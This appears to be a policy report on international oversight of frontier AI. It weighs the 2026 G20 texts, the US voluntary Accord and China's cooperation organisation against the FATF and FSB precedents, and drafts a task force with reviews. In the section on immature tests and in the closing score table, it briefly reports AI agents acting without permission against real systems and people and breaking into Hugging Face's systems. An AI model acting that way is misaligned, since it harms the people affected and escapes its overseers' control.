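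The G20 ministers published two texts on 2 September. Their statement (G20, 2026) calls on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while "allowing for engagement in international discussions", and leaves consumers to decide which AI models suit them best. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) repeats the sentence on sovereignty and asks governments to rely on existing regulators where they can and write new rules only for "novel considerations" that current law cannot handle.

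TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* called the G20 ministers' consensus statement a diplomatic win for the Trump administration, with the United States, China, Russia and Europe all supporting it. U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "a historic moment of unity" in the Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

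The texts are weaker than the American request, though. Neither contains a promise not to create new bodies, and both repeatedly use phrases such as "we aim to" and "where appropriate". Canada could argue that the danger of losing control of an AI system is the kind of novel problem that justifies new rules. Still, any government that dislikes an international body can quote a sentence agreed by ministers from most of the world's largest economies.

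The United States has been willing to lead international groups on AI when it could choose their purpose. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of June. Many of them want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, according to an expert discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The US government may therefore object less to an American-led body of allies than to one in which China, or a UN majority, has a vote.

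### Voluntary checks in Washington

American officials have been adding safety checks at home while opposing them abroad, as Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed out in Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). She said the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns.

In June Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The White House had also finished a framework for reviewing some models before deployment but had not published it by early September, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Officials were still debating whether to create a regulator like FINRA for AI.

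According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

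The Accord is still the most specific safety commitment that American companies have made to their own government, with dates that outsiders can check. Its defenders can say that the United States got six of the most important companies to accept auditors in about two months, without a summit. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, and a later president could let the Accord lapse.

### What to expect from Miami

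As of 5 December 2026, the G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. A Russian foreign ministry official quoted by RIA Novosti on 4 December said negotiators still disagreed about parts of the draft declaration. Since the G20 decides by consensus, the declaration is very unlikely to create an AI body that the United States opposes. It may repeat the ministers' sentence about national sovereignty, which would give that sentence the leaders' backing.

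A meeting between Trump and Xi could matter more than the declaration. In July, sources said the G20 summit in Miami would suit such a meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting': sources*).

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at the APEC summit that autumn, when the United States skipped the leaders' session. On the day of the Évian lunch, Wang Yi, the foreign minister, called for a cooperation organisation open to all countries. A month later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

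China argues that most countries need help to use AI and that the United States offers them a group they can't join. China presents itself as a partner that will help them build their own capabilities and narrow the "intelligence gap". The American export controls in June made that argument more convincing because even close allies lost access to a model overnight.

The experts in the July discussion were doubtful. They noted that the organisation had no Western members, few African ones and few high-level signatories, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. These were early views, given within days of the signing and reported without the speakers' names. The organisation could grow, as the tax forum did, but that forum had standards to apply and was backed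 by the threat of sanctions.

China has also signed the declarations of three AI summits, and Kratsios told reporters that it had signed the Carolina Principles. It can support national sovereignty at the G20 and promote its own organisation without much contradiction, because nothing announced so far would let that organisation inspect Chinese models.

### Should rules come first at home?

The American position is that each country should settle its own policies and then discuss them with others. This position has some merit, because international bodies have worked best where national agencies could carry out their decisions, and few countries have an agency that can stop the release of an AI model. Without agencies to apply it, an international standard would have little effect.

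The FATF's early history suggests that international standards can come before national laws. Its members wrote the Forty Recommendations when many of them had no law against money laundering, and the recommendations helped get those laws passed. National rules can also take a long time, since a government that acts alone may put its own companies at a disadvantage.

Countries that don't build frontier models also see the choice differently. Norway can pass strict laws on testing, but a developer in California could respond by not selling there. In June, only the US government was able to cut off the whole world's access to Anthropic's models. For most countries, "rules at home first" would in practice mean American rules first, so they want a say in writing them.

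### Who would sit at the table?

Carney's comparison with the FSB and the companies' call for a coalition of democracies imply different members, though they sounded alike in June. An FSB-like body would include China. Amodei's proposed body would be partly directed against China, since one of its jobs would be to keep China from getting advanced chips. Altman spoke of "globally accepted" standards, while his colleague Lehane described a forum for democratic countries.

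A group of democracies could agree faster and share sensitive information more freely. It would cover most of the leading developers, since the strongest models are American. But it would leave out the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, which are gaining customers in the United States. The steel forum had the same gap after China left. If strict tests slowed only Western companies, those companies would have good reason to lobby against the tests.

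Governments also disagree about what role the companies should have. Executives already serve with heads of state on the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and was launched in July by the UN's telecommunications agency. That commission deals mainly with internet access, where companies and governments want similar things, whereas a standards body would judge the companies' own products. It would struggle without their engineers, who know the models best, but it would lose much of its credibility if they could vote on whether their own models pass.

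### Who would test the models?

A tester needs access to the model before release, staff who understand it and the trust of everyone who relies on the results. The American government is closest to having the access and the staff. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the June order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, and the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. Other governments may not be willing to accept a safety verdict whose basis they can't see.

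An international board could earn more trust, but developers would have to give it their most valuable secrets, which the United States might forbid if China had a seat. One compromise is for national agencies to test models using shared methods and publish what they can. The network of AI institutes has started to work on such methods without China. Experts at the July discussion also wanted independent evaluators outside government, but disagreed on whether these should test models once before release or continuously afterwards.

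The auditors that American companies have promised to hire could check whether a company followed its own procedures, but a company could follow them all and still release a model that helps people build weapons. Solomon's board and the leaders who want mandatory tests are trying to prevent such releases. Someone would need the power to delay a release when a model fails, and none of the proposals specifies who would have it.

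## What would a summit have to decide for an AI standards body to last?

The FATF and the FSB left most of the work to existing bank supervisors and finance ministries, and the FATF's lists hurt the countries on them because banks reacted. Leaders who wanted a similar body for frontier AI would have less to build on. But the body would have only a few companies to watch, and its members could use powers that finance ministers lacked in 1989, such as control over advanced chips.

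### Where the comparison with finance is weakest

A government that accepted the Forty Recommendations in 1990 could hand many of them to its bank supervisor. Few governments have an equivalent agency for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and outside the EU none required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

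Richer and larger countries have the same gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, rated 24 countries. About two thirds had fairly stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only about a fifth had them for controlling how risky models are deployed. The ratings are based on public information, so they may miss what agencies do in private.

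Many of the FATF's members also lacked the necessary laws when they started, but they had agencies with inspectors and the power to withdraw licences. An AI body would often have to wait for governments to create such agencies, which takes longer than amending a banking act.

The tests are also immature. A bank examiner can check whether a bank asked for a customer's passport, but AI testers can report only that they did not find a dangerous ability in a model. Nobody can yet prove that the model lacks it. Testing can itself do harm. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and two developers described agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

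Rules with numerical thresholds become outdated quickly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) gave 10^24 calculations as an example of the training size above which a model should need a licence. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26, a hundred times higher. One obstacle to auditing AI companies well, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is that standards take years to update while models change within months. This affects reviews of countries less than tests of models, because a model may be obsolete by the time assessors publish their report, but a country's law and agency will probably still be there.

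The hardest difference to overcome is that most leading AI developers are in two rival states. Trager and colleagues point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, which made the IAEA, the UN's nuclear body, easier to run. They see less common ground on AI, though they think the same powers would all want to prevent a global catastrophe. Monitoring could add to the rivalry, because a government might use inspectors to learn how another country's companies build their models. Scholars think something similar happened at the IAEA.

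The FATF publishes its reviews, but an AI reviewer could not publish the exact question that made a model explain how to produce a pathogen. Part of each report would have to stay secret, and outsiders would have to trust the reviewers about that part.

There are few enough developers that one well-staffed agency could follow them all. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, and fewer than that train the most capable models. This advantage may not last. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If so, many more companies will soon be able to build models as dangerous as today's.

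### Two designs from 2023

Before the first AI summit, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would first set up its own AI regulator and license large models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. The organisation would then judge whether a country had written the common standards into law and could enforce them. Like the FATF, it would assess how well the laws worked as well as what they said.

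Governments would enforce the certificate by refusing to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries.

Aviation is the model for this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The American regulator can ban the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the EU have similar policies. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

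Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a country must adopt the trade bans itself to be certified. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks the rules, but here the punishment would follow unless they agreed to prevent it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel if one key market left. The backup rules of the minimum tax were vulnerable in the same way, and American companies are now exempt from them.

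Ho and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, considered a similar body and were more doubtful. They thought it would write standards too slowly, that governments might see little reason to join, and that its scope would be hard to define because a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. They also described three ways to monitor countries, which become harder to agree on as they become more intrusive. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, review one another, as in the FATF, or accept inspectors who look for large data centres, as the IAEA does with nuclear sites.

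Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the FATF adopt its standards because they think it is in their own interest. That is partly true, but most of the laws against terrorist financing came only after the FATF resumed publicly listing noncompliant countries.

Schwab and colleagues summarise some newer, more sceptical views. Anton Leicht argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity, and that other countries should concentrate on how people use AI. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, expect real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only through existing institutions.

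Leicht's objection is strong against import bans, which would matter only if they threatened American companies, but weaker against reviews, which the United States already accepts from the FATF. The Chatham House argument supports housing the body in an existing organization. But waiting for a crisis may be unnecessary, since neither the missile regime nor the FATF began with a sudden crisis.

### Levers against countries that stay out

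| Lever | Who controls it | Where it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Governments of large markets | Developers that depend on sales abroad | Few governments would ban the best models, and anyone can download open-weight ones |
| Chips | The United States and a few other countries in the supply chain | Countries that want large data centres | Useless against the United States, and China already faces controls for other reasons |
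| Cloud services | Countries where the large operators are based | Developers that rent computing power | Some developers own their data centres |
| Insurance | Private insurers | Companies that need cover to sell or use AI | Insurers have few past losses from which to set a price |
| Government purchasing | Each member's ministries | Developers that want government customers | Other developers can ignore it |

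Market access worked in aviation because a plane has to land in the country it serves. An AI model can reach foreign customers without passing through a port, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A company might also sell the same model everywhere and write better safety documents only for the strict countries. Christoph (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, thinks this makes European AI rules less likely to spread than European privacy rules were. Iradukunda (2025) argues, however, that the safety measures in the EU's code for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code would find it cheaper to follow the code everywhere.

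Governments could enforce AI standards by restricting trade in chips, which are relatively easy to stop at a border. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a system modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would give a government planning a large data centre a strong reason to pass the agency's review. It would also require the United States to tie its export controls to the agency's certification, and Washington has shown no interest in giving up its discretion over those controls.

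Cloud computing could work in a similar way. Under the licences that Trager and colleagues propose, operators of data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, could not serve unlicensed AI firms and would have to report any customer training a frontier model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* treats pressure from customers, investors and insurers as a stopgap until governments set formal requirements. That seems about right. Banks acted on the FATF's lists because regulators were already fining them for ignoring risky customers. Most companies that buy AI have no similar duty to check how a model's home country supervises its developer. Governments could create that duty first in finance, where the FSB has just published its practices for banks that adopt AI. Supervisors could ask banks to treat models from poorly rated countries as higher risk.

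Almost all of these levers work best on middle-sized countries and worst on the United States. A new body would need to offer Washington something instead, most plausibly an agreement that members accept one another's test results, so that an American company could test a model once and sell it in every member country. The companies at Évian wanted something very similar.

### A paragraph for the communiqué

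The 1989 communiqué gave the FATF a job, a membership, a convenor and a deadline in a few lines. An equivalent for the Geneva summit of June 2027 could read:

> We will convene a task force on the oversight of frontier AI. Summit participants and other interested governments may join if they agree to a review of their own oversight. Switzerland will call the first meeting by 30 September 2027, and we invite the OECD to provide a secretariat. By 31 March 2028 the task force will publish minimum requirements for testing frontier models before release, reporting serious incidents and protecting confidential information. National authorities will implement these requirements. By 30 June 2029 the task force will publish its first reviews of members. It will then close unless at least eight members decide to continue it.

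The wording leaves out much of what the 2026 proposals contain. It does not create a regulator, and it leaves all decisions about particular models to national authorities, which fits the G20 ministers' sentence about sovereignty. "Task force" also sounds temporary, as it did in 1989, and a government that opposes new institutions can more easily join a group with an end date than a board.

The summit's most important decision would be the condition for joining. The FATF had to persuade countries that were already members to accept reviews, and the Financial Stability Forum never managed to. If countries have to agree to reviews when they join, governments that want only a place to talk will stay away. A longer text could follow later, modeled on the FATF mandate, including its clause that the president owes a duty to the FATF alone while in office. An AI body that borrows staff from rival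 countries' institutes would need the same rule for those staff.

The OECD is a sensible host because it already houses the FATF, the tax forum and the Global Partnership on AI, and it collects companies' answers to the Hiroshima questions. China belongs to the FATF even though it is not an OECD member. The OECD's own AI work could make the task force look redundant, as may have happened to IPEEC at the International Energy Agency. Giving the task force its own budget and chair would help.

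The end date draws partly on *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which contains a term sheet for a small independent body that would judge AI companies' answers about who holds control but have no power to stop anyone. If no laboratory or fund took part within two years, the body would dissolve and say so publicly. This is a good way to keep a body from meeting for years without the members that matter. But the steel forum shows the risk of an expiry date that can be extended only by unanimous agreement. Under the rule above, eight governments could keep the task force going even if a large member left.

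Switzerland might want a wider group. Its environment minister, Albert Rösti, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the UN's Dialogue in July, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Companies and charities could comment on drafts and supply experts without voting on the requirements or the ratings.

### The first 24 months

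| Period | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2027 | Members each send someone from their AI institute and someone from a ministry that can change the law. They choose a chair and sign an agreement with the OECD. | First meeting |
| October 2027–March 2028 | They write no more than 20 requirements, starting from the institutes' testing guide, the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima questions. | Published report |
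| April–June 2028 | Each member answers a detailed questionnaire about its own laws and practice. | Published answers and ministers' endorsement |
| July–December 2028 | Assessors review two members, one with a frontier developer and one without. All members practise handling a serious incident together. | Two draft reviews |
| January–June 2029 | Members debate the drafts, correct the method and set dates for reviewing everyone else. | Published reviews and a decision to continue or close |

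Before the Bletchley summit, Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit. Four summits have been held since, and no government has started work on it. A nine-month deadline for the requirements follows the FATF's first deadline and leaves the hard work to officials.

The members would start with a detailed questionnaire because the yes-or-no form the FATF tried first produced so little information. The two pilot reviews would have six months each, a third of the minimum time for a full FATF evaluation, so assessors would have to examine fewer things.

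The requirements should come in two layers so that they can keep up with the technology. Ministers would endorse a short text that rarely changes. For example, it might require that a public agency be able to test a model before release. The institutes would keep a technical annex of current tests and thresholds, and revise it every three months without asking ministers.

### What a review would rate

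| Question | Evidence | Sign of a low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Does the government know which developers and data centres to watch? | Registers, chip purchases, reports of large training runs | Officials hear of a model when it launches |
| Can a public agency test a model before release? | Laws, signed agreements, dates of access | Access depends on the company's goodwill |
| Are the tests good enough? | Staff, methods, one test that another country's institute repeats | The second team finds dangers the first one missed |
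| Can someone delay or restrict a release? | Legal powers, past decisions, an exercise | Nobody knows who would decide |
| Do other countries hear about serious incidents in time? | Incident reports and their dates | They learn about them from the press |
| Can the agency keep secrets? | Security checks, vetting of staff | Developers have good reason to withhold models |

Assessors could give a country one of the FATF's four marks, from high to low, on each question, and a separate mark for whether the relevant law exists. They would publish the marks with their reasons and put technical details in a sealed annex for the reviewers. As in the FATF, a government could change its report only if all members agreed. A country with no frontier developer would skip the questions about testing before release, and assessors would look more closely at its data centres and its controls on the use of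 foreign models.

Some of the table's judgements would be awkward to make for the United States. The country would probably do well on testing because its institute has agreements with developers. But its government has no general power to delay a release, only the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Assessors would have to decide whether a power meant for exports, and used without a public test result, counts as oversight.

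Qiao and colleagues have already built much of a checklist, with 22 indicators in six groups and five grades from S down to D. Only about a quarter of their 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries and running joint exercises. Their method could not replace a visit, because officials rarely publish how quickly a company gave them access. They also insist that the results are not a ranking of countries. The organisation that compared these governments on testing and incident reporting is Chinese-led. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and a co-leader at Cambridge also helped write the paper on certifying countries. This suggests that some people in China would accept the questions, even if they might not accept the assessors.

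Members would need to agree on what "serious incident" means before rating anyone on reporting. According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared California's law with the EU's and found that the two use different categories of harm. They also found no duty to report near misses.

### Staff and money

If national institutes do the testing, the body can stay small. A staff of forty, about the size of the FSB's and a little over half the size of the FATF's, would cost about €7 million a year at the FATF's average cost per person, or 16 million Swiss francs at the FSB's. The €7 million figure is too low because governments pay some of the FATF's borrowed staff. If sixteen members, the number that started the FATF, split the cost equally, each would pay up to a million francs a year, about a sixth of the cost of the Geneva summit's main event.

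Testing models is much more expensive. The British government put an initial £100 million, several times the FATF's yearly budget, into the taskforce that became its AI institute in 2023. An international laboratory would cost at least as much and would compete with the national institutes for the same few engineers. It would also need the models, which the developers and their governments are unlikely to send abroad.

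Assessors would be the scarcest resource. Reviewing 16 members every two years means eight reviews a year. If each review takes six assessors six weeks, that is 288 weeks of work a year, or about six full-time people. That is a small number, but they would be the people every institute and AI company most wants to keep, so an AI body should copy the FATF's quotas of assessors from the start.

### What a poor rating would cost

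A first poor rating should bring a country some embarrassment and a deadline of about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve, the other members could stop accepting its test results, and its developers would have to repeat their tests in each market. Ministries could then stop buying its models, and bank supervisors could treat them as riskier. Members would reserve limits on chips and cloud services for countries that refused to cooperate at all, much as the FATF reserves countermeasures for Iran and North Korea.

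The effect would vary by country. A middle-sized country hoping to attract foreign developers to new data centres could lose much of that investment, while a country that only uses AI would be barely affected. For the United States, the main cost would fall on companies that had to test the same model several times. They might press Washington to fix the problem, as remittance companies pressed the Philippine government after the FATF listed the country.

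No one can quantify any of this, and economists still disagree about how much the FATF's grey list costs the countries on it. The threat could still work if governments believed it.

### Who should start?

| | G7 and invited partners | United States and China | All states, through the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Ready staff, some trust, most of the leading developers | Covers almost all leading developers | Countries that bear the risk have a vote |
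| Likely first agreement | Testing requirements and reviews | Warnings about serious incidents | Principles and help for poorer countries |
| Main danger | The United States holds the presidency in 2027, and China may never join | Ends when relations sour | Slow, and any single text invites a long dispute |
| Closest precedent | FATF | Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | IAEA conferences on nuclear security |

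Ho and colleagues expect a club of like-minded countries to decide faster but to have more trouble bringing others in later. The FATF's slow growth partly supports this. Trager and colleagues also accept starting small and add that a working club could make a wider agreement easier because outsiders would have something to lose by refusing.

Canada is the most active G7 government on this subject, but it hasn't yet offered to pay for a new body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters on 3 December that governments need to set up a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). When reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI, neither of which would give a new body an office (The Canadian Press,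 *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

An agreement between the United States and China would cover the most important developers at once, but it might not survive a dispute between the two countries. The United States and Russia led a joint initiative against nuclear terrorism that stopped when they fell out over Ukraine. A narrow agreement to warn each other about serious incidents would be worth having even if it lasted only a few years. It would be a poor basis for reviews, because those need assessors whom both governments are willing to let in.

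The UN has the best claim to represent everyone, and a body open to all countries can still give weight to those with the technology. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves seats for whichever ten members are currently most advanced in nuclear power. But governments would need years to write and ratify a treaty founding a similar body for AI.

The best starting group is probably a version of the first, launched at Geneva instead of at the G7. Switzerland has no frontier developer to protect and no quarrel with the United States or China over AI. The institutes' network would supply most of the people, and China would be invited on the same terms as everyone else. China would probably decline at first because of the reviews. Unlike the steel forum, the task force could still do useful work without China, such as reviewing how France or South Korea supervises its developers.

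American refusal would be more serious, because the EU would then be the only member that legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and the body would have very few frontier developers to supervise. It could still prepare standards for a later American government to adopt, much as the tax forum had standards ready when rich countries changed their minds in 2009, but eight governments might not keep paying for that for long.

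### How present arrangements score

| Condition | What exists in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that leaders felt | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and allies lost access to American models overnight, but leaders disagree about what follows | Partly met |
| A narrow first task | The institutes' network works on how to measure models | Met |
| A host or funder with staff | The British institute coordinates the network, and the OECD hosts other AI work, but the network has no permanent staff | Partly met |
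| National agencies able to carry out decisions | Some capable institutes, with almost no power to delay a release | Partly met |
| Regular review of members | Companies describe themselves to the OECD, and nobody examines governments on site | Absent |
| A cost for outsiders | Chip controls exist, but no government ties them to safety oversight | Absent |
| A way in for newcomers | Summits and the UN Dialogue are open, but the network has no Chinese member | Partly met |
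| Backing from the largest economies | The United States takes part in the network but opposes new bodies, and China is building its own | Partly met |

Some of these scores are debatable. One could mark backing from the largest economies as absent, because the two powers don't support the same body. One could also count the summer's incidents as a crisis that leaders felt, given the joint call at the UN that September for stronger oversight.

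The two missing conditions need different decisions. Governments could begin reviews at a summit, with volunteers, a borrowed office and no new laws. Attaching consequences to a bad result takes longer, because legislators, bank supervisors and the officials who license chip exports would each have to agree to use the ratings. They are unlikely to agree until they have seen some reviews and judged the assessors fair.
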